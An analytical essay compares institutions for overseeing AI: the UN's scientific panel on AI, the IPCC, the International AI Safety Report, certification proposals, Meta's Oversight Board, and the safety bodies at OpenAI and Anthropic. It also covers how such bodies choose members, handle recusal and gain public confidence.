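Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988, and its membership grew to 195 governments. It does no research of its own. Scientists write its reports unpaid, in roughly this order:

1. Governments agree on the outline of a report.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists, whom the governments elect, chooses among them.
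3. The authors assess the published research and write the chapters. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts.
4. The authors draft a short summary for policymakers, and government delegates approve it line by line.
5. The governments accept the full report without rewriting its chapters.

The authors attend the approval meeting and can reject wording that contradicts their chapters. Delegates can therefore remove a true statement from the summary fairly easily, but inserting a false one is much harder.

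Pouget and colleagues credit this procedure with carrying the IPCC's findings directly into national and international policy, but it doesn't commit governments to much. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait blocked a conference text that would have "welcomed" the report. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

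The procedure is also slow. Pouget and colleagues put a full cycle at five to seven years, and a panel that began work on AI five years ago would have started before ChatGPT existed. The IPCC trades salience for legitimacy, in the terms Cash and colleagues use.

Delegates also cut content. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead an IPCC chapter on international cooperation, complained in 2014 that they had removed almost three-quarters of the matching part of the summary because each passage made some government uncomfortable. The full chapter kept the material, but few ministers read the chapters. Critics have also accused the IPCC of making its forecasts too optimistic for the sake of compromise. Forecasts about AI are even less certain, so delegates would have more room to bargain over them.

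### Forty experts at the United Nations

The UN's AI panel gives governments much less control over the text. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in a yearly report, and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. They may inform policy but not prescribe it, and they must leave out military uses. The resolution does not give them access to developers' models or staff, so they review existing knowledge about AI rather than assess whether a particular model is safe to release.

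The Secretary-General chose the candidates through an open call, which drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations. He had to balance expertise, region and gender, and could pick no more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation. The General Assembly then voted on his list as a whole. The panel's members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

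The Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025, but the appointments in February 2026 were more contentious. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States asked for a vote and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The appointments were approved by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 countries cast no vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Two Americans still sit on the panel, because members do not represent their governments.

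Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a large state-owned bank. The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members to keep their disclosures up to date. But it doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures, and it has no rule on recusing members from matters in which they have an interest.

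Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that in negotiations over the panel, his side wanted governments to have some say over its administration and a bigger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep the technology companies at a distance, but four of the panel's 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company.

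The negotiators could not agree on detailed rules, so they left the panel to write its own. In the IPCC, an assembly of all member governments decides how to handle conflicts of interest, drafts and disagreements. The AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must both write and administer such rules. In February, the British delegate asked the panel's members to agree on how they would weigh evidence and settle differences, and to publish what they agreed.

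The panel's members serve three-year terms, but the General Assembly may decide in a 2027 review whether to continue the panel, and the panel's first comprehensive report is due that same year (United Nations, 2026). Members who want the panel to survive might hesitate to offend many governments in that report.

### The preliminary report and its critics

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. It found that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see only the results that companies choose to share. The panel wrote that without standard, independent testing like that used for medicines and aircraft, confidence in safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

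A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had smoothed over its disagreements, although its task includes documenting them. The panel describes its findings as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Readers can't tell whether one member or 15 doubted a claim about catastrophic risk.

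The criticism is fair about the members but less fair about the evidence. The panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, and it reports some conflicting results. For example, employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel doesn't describe any disagreements among its members, or explain how much agreement a sentence needed to be included.

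A week before the criticism appeared, Ressa told reporters in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General* that a group of 40 scientists moves towards the centre, and that contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Her account explains the report's smooth tone, but it also largely supports the critics' point, because the report omits the disagreements that shaped it.

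A little arithmetic shows how much a rule of full agreement can leave out. Suppose a statement is true, and each of 40 members has only a 2% chance of objecting to it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody objects is

0.98^40 ≈ 0.45

The statement would be left out more often than not. Real members persuade each other, and "broad consensus" presumably tolerates a few objections, so the panel will have left out less than this implies. Even so, readers can infer very little from the absence of a warning, though one that survives such a process deserves attention.

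Tucker and colleagues also say that the panel criticises developers for testing themselves but relies on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. This is only partly right for the two examples they give. The panel's chart of benchmark scores uses data from Epoch AI, a research institute, and its estimate of how fast AI agents are improving appears to come from METR. Neither is a developer, though METR depends on developers for access. The panel could have explained how far it trusted each source, but it was unlikely to find much better evidence, because its mandate is to analyse existing research and developers hold most of the data.

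The critics asked two questions about the panel's independence from governments. The first was whether states could filter its reports, as they do the IPCC's summaries. The United Nations says the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The second was about the secretariat, which the UN's technology office coordinates although that office has policy aims of its own. Oweke writes that governments had not wanted to give the office this job. The panel says the people who help draft and edit its reports take instructions on content only from the panel.

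The critics have the stronger case on members' interests. They want the panel to publish every member's declaration of interests, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts, and to set up a standing committee with rules on recusal. The preliminary report gives only each member's name and country. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential, but a committee reviews them. The critics disclose their own interests in their article. One of them sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the article's publisher has received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund also supports the panel.

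At the July briefing, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to analyse new models before their release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Avoiding recommendations probably helps the panel keep members from both the United States and China, but it leaves others to make the case for testing models before release.

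### A report with one editor

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which handles disagreement differently. Britain commissioned the report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Like the UN panel, the report reviews existing research. It concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks.

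States can advise on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* but don't control its content. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated someone to its advisory panel (Bengio, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts had full discretion over the content. Under the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, the chair should seek consensus among the advisers and make the final decision if they can't agree.

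An adviser who loses the argument can put a dissent on record, as the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notes. The Irish adviser did this in the interim report, objecting that its tone was "excessively negative". Readers learned who disagreed and why, and the objection didn't delay the report.

The report relies too heavily on one person's judgement and reputation. Britain also set the procedures alone, and most of the countries that took part in the first edition were rich. Because Bengio helped to lead both the UN panel and the safety report, readers may wrongly take any agreement between them as confirmation from two independent groups.

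### Separating the scientists from the diplomats

Pouget and colleagues wrote their 2024 paper after a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, held with researchers at Oxford. They concluded that no single body could be fast, expert, independent and acceptable to every government, and proposed two bodies instead.

The UN would run the first body, with governments closely involved, as they are in the IPCC. It would cover benefits as well as risks, since many countries worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. A report might take several years. The second body would publish at least once a year on the risks of the most advanced systems. Independent scientists would be in charge of the text, and governments would do little more than endorse the list of questions. The UN could use the second body's findings without negotiating them.

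The second body would need a permanent host, and each candidate had a weakness. Government AI safety institutes had technical knowledge and contacts in the industry, but only ten countries and the EU had committed to setting them up. The OECD had long experience with yearly expert reports, but China was unlikely to join as an equal. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations from around the world, had the widest reach, but its funding was uncertain.

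The UN built something close to the arrangement they warned against. They feared that a scientist-led process inside the UN would water down the material on AI risks and fail to win over governments. The first fear looks exaggerated so far, since Tucker and colleagues complain that the preliminary report gives catastrophic risk too much prominence. The second is harder to judge because most voting countries backed the panel, but the country with the most computing power opposed it and might have opposed a panel of diplomats just as strongly.

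In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to combine both roles in one institution. Their Oxford proposal had a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government, and a separate council of 40 states. The experts would write the yearly report. The council could amend the report's wording only with a two-thirds majority for each change, and outvoted states could add dissenting footnotes.

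A two-thirds majority would take 27 of the 40 votes, so a single government couldn't delete a politically awkward sentence, though it sometimes can in the IPCC. However, 27 governments could rewrite a finding against the experts' advice. The design would be safer if the experts could veto any wording that contradicted their evidence, as IPCC authors can.

| | IPCC | UN AI panel | International AI Safety Report | Morse and colleagues' design |
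|---|---|---|---|---|
| What states do | Nominate authors; approve outline and summary | Appoint the members | Nominate advisers | Amend and approve the report |
| Who settles disputed wording | Governments, by consensus, with authors present | The members, by "broad consensus" | The chair | Council of 40 states, by two-thirds |
| Time between main reports | Five to seven years | One year | About one year | One year |

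None of these designs solves the shortage of data. Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries, which would collect test results and usage figures from developers, remove what is commercially sensitive and pass on the rest. Government safety institutes or a nonprofit set up by the industry could do this. A panel would then see more than what companies choose to publish, provided the companies had a reason to give the intermediary accurate figures.

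### From assessment to certification

Sam Altman has proposed an international body with a stronger role, which would certify countries and companies. In 2023, he and two colleagues at OpenAI made a similar proposal for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency that would inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and restrict how developers could use models.

Certification requires much more of member states than assessment does. The experts on an assessment panel can report that they disagree, but a certifier has to decide whether a company passes, so its member states must first agree on what counts as safe. They must also let foreign inspectors into laboratories that their security services regard as strategic assets. An assessment panel can correct a mistake in next year's report, but a company wrongly refused certification could lose a year's sales.

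There must also be consequences for not having a certificate. In 2023, Robert Trager, who worked on both Oxford proposals, and other researchers suggested that an international organisation should certify each country's system of AI regulation, leaving the country to supervise its own companies. Members would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries. The organisation wouldn't have to inspect every developer, but members would have to give up useful products to enforce the rules.

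Aviation shows that certifying countries can work. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the agency restored the rating in September 2023. Mexico had good reason to fix the problems because its airlines needed American passengers. An AI body would have far less leverage over the United States, which according to the UN panel has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. If the body refused to certify the United States, other members would have to turn away many of the best models. The US government also seems unlikely to accept a foreign inspector, since it voted against a panel with no powers.

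The United States and China could do more together, since their companies build almost all the leading general-purpose models. Axios reported in September that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on advanced AI after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. They also planned a channel for discussing AI incidents, with another exchange due by November. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government appears to have announced a joint review of a model or an incident. American and Chinese officials have shared a safety review before, on the Joint Authorities Technical Review of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, but in that case Boeing needed China's approval for the aircraft to fly there.

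## The case for a standing board with binding decisions

A company can promise to obey an outside board without waiting for governments to agree. Meta made that promise to its Oversight Board, which began work in 2020 and can overrule the company on whether a post stays on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. Two of the board's members, law professor Kenji Yoshino and lawyer Ronaldo Lemos, think AI developers should create something similar.

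In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) accept that AI needs legislation but expect it to arrive late. A standing board could act in the meantime and, unlike most forms of self-regulation, could make decisions that bind the company.

Supporters of a standing board set out some minimum conditions. The company must not be able to punish the board for a decision it dislikes, so the board's funding should be irrevocable, and members should serve fixed, staggered terms and be removed early only for good cause. Members should come from around the world, because the products cross borders. The board should publish its reasons so that critics can examine them and later decisions can build on them. It should judge the company against standards that the company can't change whenever they become inconvenient, such as a charter or international human rights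 law. Some decisions would bind the company and others would only advise it, but the company would have to respond publicly to both.

Binding decisions make a safety promise easier to believe. A developer can sincerely promise in January to delay any dangerous model, then find in June that its tests are ambiguous and a rival is about to launch. Executives who own shares will be tempted to read the tests generously, while board members who gain nothing from the launch have less reason to. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier likewise argue in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that an external board is a more credible commitment than an internal one, partly because a contract can give its decisions legal force.

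### How the Oversight Board works

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust and cannot take back what it has paid in. The trust funds a separate company, which pays the members and staff. Under the bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta selects the trustees. The board votes on candidates for membership, and the trustees then formally appoint or reject them. Members serve three-year terms, up to a maximum of nine years, and the trustees can remove them early only for breaking the code of conduct.

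Suppose Meta removes a Kenyan journalist's photograph of a police shooting because it is too violent. She appeals to Meta, loses, and has 15 days to ask the board for a review. Meta can also refer cases it finds significant and difficult. A committee of board members has up to 90 days to choose which cases to hear. If the committee picks hers, staff assign it to a panel of five members, usually at random, with at least one from sub-Saharan Africa. The panel reads her statement and Meta's reasons, consults outside experts if it wishes, and votes in private, with no abstentions allowed. The whole board sees the draft decision, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. The board aims to finish within 90 days of announcing that it will hear a case, or 30 days if the case is urgent.

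If the journalist wins, Meta has to restore her photograph within seven days unless that would break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context, although it decides whether it has the technical capacity to act on them. The panel might also recommend that Meta relax its rule on violent images in news reports, which could affect millions of posts. That recommendation is advisory, so Meta can reject it, but it has to respond publicly within 60 days.

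The board's binding power therefore covers individual posts, while Meta keeps control of the rules. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced the end of Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and looser rules on subjects such as immigration. The board could not stop these changes, though three months later it criticised the company for acting "hastily", according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. A board with the same powers at an AI developer could overturn a chatbot's refusal to answer one question but could only advise against releasing a dangerous model. To improve safety much, it would need binding power over company policy and model releases.

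### What counts as adoption

Yoshino and Lemos report that the Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations, and that by the board's own count Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. The Oversight Board (2026) says it assesses this independently and requires Meta to prove that it has implemented a change.

The figure covers more than implemented recommendations. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* lists 74% of 317 recommendations as "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". Work that Meta was already doing is weak evidence of the board's influence, and work in progress may never be finished. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* later reported the number as the share that Meta had "ultimately implemented".

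Meta's completion rate depends heavily on whether work in progress counts. The appendix to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) lists 89 recommendations, with 21 marked as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long term and 2 as needing no further updates. Only 24% are complete, but the share rises to 79% if work in progress is included. Neither percentage is a fair estimate of the overall record, because Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December, according to the report, and the appendix presumably leaves out many that it had already finished. Counting recommendations also gives a clearer label on a post the same weight as a new policy for a billion users.

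### Power that depends on Meta

The board resembles a court in some ways. It publishes written reasons, including dissents, and Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) explains that panels should generally follow past decisions. But its authority depends on Meta's consent, and Meta sets its remit, which excludes WhatsApp, private messages and Marketplace listings.

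Meta can't easily take back powers it has granted the board, because the bylaws require two-thirds of the members to consent. Facebook's *LLC Agreement* (2019) similarly required both the company and a majority of members to agree to changes to the charter. These rules protect the board from a sudden loss of powers, but Meta can still weaken it by sending it fewer cases and less money.

Meta may already have begun withdrawing support from its Oversight Board. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, slowed its referrals, and might stop paying after 2028. A month later, the board announced new money to keep it running through 2028, and its co-chair Paolo Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would continue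 to refer difficult cases. CNA puts the new money at $13 million. In 2024, Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years.

Irrevocable funding protects only the money a company has already handed over. Board members who hope for another payment in 2029 still have a reason not to annoy Meta in 2028. A permanent endowment would remove that reason, but if a board costs $30 million a year and can safely spend 4% of its endowment annually, it needs $750 million at the start ($30 million ÷ 0.04).

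### Cross-check

Even a board with secure funding and binding powers can fail if the company controls the evidence. In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal published an investigation of cross-check, a Facebook system that gave prominent users extra review before the company enforced its rules against them. Some of these users' posts stayed up because the review came late or never happened. According to internal documents the Journal obtained, the system covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020.

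The board had learned of cross-check earlier that year, when it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump. Facebook did not mention the system when it referred the case, and did so only after the board asked whether Trump's account had gone through the ordinary process. It later told the board that cross-check applied to a "small number of decisions". In October the board wrote that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming", and the company admitted that the phrase "small number of decisions" could mislead people.

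The board had therefore ruled on one of the most famous accounts on Facebook without a clear idea of how the company treated such accounts. It learned the scale of the system from a newspaper report based on a whistleblower's disclosures. After the scandal, Facebook asked the board for an advisory opinion on cross-check and gave it much more information. In December 2022, when the most damaging facts were already public, the board concluded that the system seemed to serve Meta's business interests more directly than its human rights commitments.

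Meta still has a strong hand over evidence. The 2025 bylaws let a panel request further information that it reasonably needs, but Meta may refuse if it judges that the panel doesn't need it, or if it has legal, privacy or safety concerns. A larger panel would not solve this problem. If each of five members is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that a majority is right is

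10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If five board members are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, a majority vote will be right about 84% of the time. But if all five rely on the same misleading file, they will tend to make the same mistake, and voting will improve their accuracy very little.

### From posts to forecasts

The panel in the journalist's case can look at her photograph, but a board that decides whether a developer may release a model has to forecast what millions of users, or the model itself, might do with abilities that testers may not have found. People who judge free speech cases well could be poor at such forecasting. Schuett and colleagues note that no existing external ethics board seems to require full-time work, and that part-time members may struggle with complex, high-stakes reviews. A developer could also delay giving the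 board information or bury it in long documents. The board would need its own technical staff, or evaluators with enough access to check the developer's claims.

It would also need a way to find cases other than through appeals, because people whom an unreleased model might harm don't know that they have anything to appeal. Before an accident, complaints come mostly from users whose requests a model has refused or whose accounts the developer has closed, so a board that waited for appeals would hear mainly that the developer was too strict. The Oversight Board's own work on AI also tends to focus on excessive restriction. In July it published a study of how 10 models could restrict free expression, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. That subject suits the board's expertise but has little to do with catastrophic risk.

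A charter could instead send every major release to the board and let employees and evaluators refer other concerns. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could oversee releases and act as a trusted contact for whistleblowers. A board for one developer could probably examine every important model, whereas the Oversight Board, which has issued roughly 40 decisions a year, can hear only a tiny fraction of disputes about posts.

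An AI board would have to work faster than the Oversight Board, whose limit even for urgent cases is 30 days, which equals the longest review in Hassabis's plan. Until the Oversight Board decides, Meta may leave the disputed post up or take it down, and it can later restore a photograph that it wrongly removed. An AI board would need the developer to hold the model back until the board has decided, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

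Human rights law offers a lot of guidance on speech but very little on how large a risk of disaster is acceptable. A board could avoid part of this problem by holding a developer to its own published commitments, which Yoshino and Lemos accept as a possible standard. For example, a developer might have promised not to release any model that gives novices "substantial" help in making a pathogen. In a trial, students with the model might complete six of ten laboratory steps correctly, and students without it four. The board would have to decide whether two extra steps are substantial and explain why. A panel of scientists and lawyers could do that reasonably well, and its answer would guide later cases. But the board could not help much if the developer had promised too little.

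### Bodies inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Two developers already have internal bodies with formal power over safety. OpenAI announced in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee could stop the release of a model. heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* pointed out that every member also sat on OpenAI's board, so it was unclear how the committee could be independent.

OpenAI strengthened the committee in October 2025, when it agreed the terms of its restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The committee now belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but not serve on the board. Formally, this gives the committee the power over releases that a copy of the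 Oversight Board would lack.

Outsiders can't easily tell when the committee uses this power. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The report does not mention the committee, which may have ordered the delay, approved it or played no part. A published decision like the Oversight Board's would have made the committee's role clear.

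Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works more indirectly, through trustees who have no financial stake in the company and who choose directors instead of ruling on releases. Yoshino and Lemos note that the directors it has appointed now hold a majority on Anthropic's board. That majority could replace a reckless chief executive, but the trustees have no procedure for blocking a particular model. Yoshino and Lemos call the trust "genuinely innovative" but object that its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders can override it in ways that outsiders barely understand. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The company described this as a failsafe. It is a sensible protection against trustees who behave badly, but shareholders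 could also use it to overrule trustees who make correct but unpopular decisions.

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but they could not make the decision last. They said only that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, and within five days Altman was returning and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The directors had struggled to get information from the company. One of the three who left, Helen Toner, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The directors also never gave the staff a convincing explanation for the dismissal.

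### What a binding contract can do

An external board would have different weaknesses. Schuett and colleagues stress that even a binding decision can't physically force a company to comply, and that the worst legal consequence is liability for breaking a contract. A rich developer might prefer to pay damages, as some brokerages do with FINRA's fines. The contract should therefore let the board ask a judge to order the developer to stop the release.

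Board members can also go public or resign. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Axon paused the project amid the outcry, and later that year it set up a new council to comment on a limited number of products. The resignations probably helped stop a bad idea, but because of them Axon also lost the people best placed to prevent similar mistakes.

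A good contract for an AI board would borrow one more rule from the courts, where a judge may assume that evidence a party has hidden or destroyed would have hurt that party's case. If a developer withheld test results or records that the board had asked for, the release would wait until the developer handed them over. This would give the developer a reason to produce the evidence quickly, which Facebook lacked in 2021. Developers might object that a board could abuse this rule by asking for endless documents, so the contract would also need a deadline and someone to settle disputes about what the board needed.

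Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept such a powerful board, because it would take power away from them. They also suggest that one board could serve several companies, which would spread the cost and build expertise. The Oversight Board would like to serve several companies, but GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* relays a report that Meta has so far declined to pursue the idea, and Engadget found no other company that had publicly shown interest. Yoshino and Lemos want AI developers to accept binding oversight before a catastrophe, whereas Meta created its board only after several crises.

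## Who sits on the body and who pays for it

Insiders on a review body bring knowledge, and developers are more likely to accept bad news from them. Outsiders have less to lose by delivering bad news. Few candidates combine these advantages, so the practical dispute is over how many insiders to admit and what they may decide.

### Representatives and individuals

Some members represent a company, government, charity or other group, which can usually replace them. Others serve as individuals and take no instructions. A former OpenAI engineer could serve as an individual and a law professor could represent a consumer group, so a member's background doesn't determine which kind they are. Members of the UN's AI panel serve as individuals, while FINRA's board has both public governors and governors elected by member firms.

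Members who represent a group can make that group more likely to accept the body's decisions. If a developer's delegate votes for a testing rule, the developer will find it awkward to reject the rule later. But delegates may also trade votes. Suppose a board has nine members, three each from developers, governments and civil society. Any two groups together have a majority, so the developers could support a government's wish for secrecy in return for a less critical report. Members who serve as individuals have less to trade and can change their minds without an organization's approval, but their agreement commits nobody else.

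The rules for how members join and leave a review body matter as much as their backgrounds. A developer that picks its own reviewers will tend to pick people it finds reasonable, which is why members of Meta's Oversight Board vote on candidates before the trustees appoint them. Fixed terms protect members less if they are renewable, since a member who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it.

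Recusal addresses a conflict of interest in a single case. A member who owns shares in the developer or worked on the model withdraws and lets the others decide. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that evaluators may hire people from AI companies who cannot sell their shares for some time. These hires could still review other developers' models, although a finding that hurt a competitor of their former employer might raise the value of their shares.

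A cooling-off period is a compulsory wait between working for a reviewer and working for a company it reviews. American law, for example, bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if a member of the audit team became the company's finance chief without waiting a year. The wait discourages reviewers from using a review to impress a future employer. Making a developer's former employees wait before they become reviewers does more harm in AI, because someone who left two years ago may never have used the developer's current methods. A short wait, with recusal from cases about the former employer, would keep reviewers' knowledge more current but would look worse to a suspicious public.

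### Four bodies and their members

After the two 737 MAX crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked other regulators to help examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review began in April 2019 with specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the EU. Christopher Hart, a former head of the US National Transportation Safety Board, chaired the review, and Boeing had no seat on it.

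The FAA had set up the review and chosen its chair, but in their October report the reviewers criticised FAA staff's limited grasp of the new software and described signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who approved designs on the agency's behalf. Most of the reviewers were free to make these criticisms because they worked for other governments. Those governments could also keep the aircraft out of their airspace, so the FAA needed to regain their confidence.

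The regulators agreed on the facts but not on what to do. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, the EU's regulator followed in January 2021, and China's waited until December 2021. Congress tightened the law on aircraft certification, but it had run its own investigation, so it's hard to say how much the joint review contributed. The model would be hard to copy for AI because few governments have their own specialists to send.

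The US Cyber Safety Review Board included both government officials and security experts who kept their industry jobs. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 to study major cyberattacks, and its deputy chair was Heather Adkins, a Google executive. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. Adkins recused herself from the board's review of the attack because Google competes with Microsoft, and Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, took her place.

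In April 2024, the board reported that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The board could not compel evidence, but Microsoft cooperated and, after repeated questions from the board, corrected its public explanation of how the hackers might have obtained the key. Although a competitor's executive held a senior position on the board, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Recusal probably helped, but Microsoft also had a strong reason to be conciliatory, since the victims worked for one of its biggest customers.

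If a frontier AI body took the same approach and gave seats to three rival developers, each developer's representative would have to withdraw from cases about their own company or its competitors, which would leave them almost nothing to decide. Company representatives could still help write tests and explain technical evidence, so an advisory group seems a better place for them than the panel that votes on findings.

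In January 2025, the new Trump administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and never finished the investigation. Because the department dismissed every committee at once, the dismissals are poor evidence that it was punishing the board for its findings. They do show that expertise and careful recusals don't protect a board's independence if one official can remove all its members.

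In March 2019, Google named eight people to an external AI council that would advise it on ethical questions such as facial recognition. The company wanted a range of views and included Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against her because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew, and Google closed the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

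Google chose people to represent different groups but did not let those groups choose their own representatives, so it took the blame for a controversial member without gaining any group's commitment to the council. A public call for nominations might have exposed the dispute earlier, though some employees would have objected to James however she was appointed. The episode does not show whether such a council could have restrained Google, which planned only a few meetings a year and gave the council no power over products.

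The Global Network Initiative has civil society representatives on its board, where companies hold half the seats. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Its member companies promise to resist improper government demands for censorship and user data, and outside assessors check whether they do.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and founding member, left in October 2013. Edward Snowden had revealed how much data the US National Security Agency was collecting, and secrecy laws prevented the companies from discussing it with their fellow members. The foundation said it could no longer put its name to joint statements, and blamed the government's secrecy more than the companies. But as a member, it had been vouching for practices it couldn't examine.

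The initiative survived the departure. Groups such as Human Rights Watch stayed, and three months later the initiative published its first assessments, which found that all three founding companies were complying with its principles. Nobody seems to have measured whether outsiders trusted those assessments less. Still, the case shows that a well-known organisation represented on a body can withdraw its endorsement by leaving. An individual member usually has no comparable endorsement to withdraw, and can be replaced.

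### What raises public confidence

Most people have never heard of these disputes and may not care who sits on a review body. The best evidence comes from other international organisations. For *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019), Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016.

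They assigned people at random to one of seven groups. Six groups read a one-sentence description of a good feature of an organisation, such as "the United Nations (UN) holds its meetings about military conflicts in public", and the control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. Each person did this for the UN's work on conflict, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The table gives the average difference from the control group.

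| Feature described | Rise in confidence, in points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Improves democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Makes decisions efficiently | 0.46 |
| Makes decisions openly | 0.43 |
| Distributes benefits equally | 0.38 |
| Solves problems effectively | 0.37 |
| Gives an equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

All six effects were statistically significant. The largest is about the same size as the gap in the control group between confidence in the UN's security work and confidence in the IMF, although the effects look small. Equal say, the feature most closely related to who sits on a body, had the smallest effect. Dellmuth and colleagues compared the features only with the control group, not with each other, so the exact order of the effects may be partly due to chance.

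The results also varied between organisations. Five of the six features raised confidence in the IMF, and two raised confidence in the UN's security work. None significantly affected confidence in the UN's climate body. One possible reason is that people already had firm opinions about climate policy less than a year after countries signed the Paris Agreement. Another is that people demand more of an organisation with more power, and the climate body has very little.

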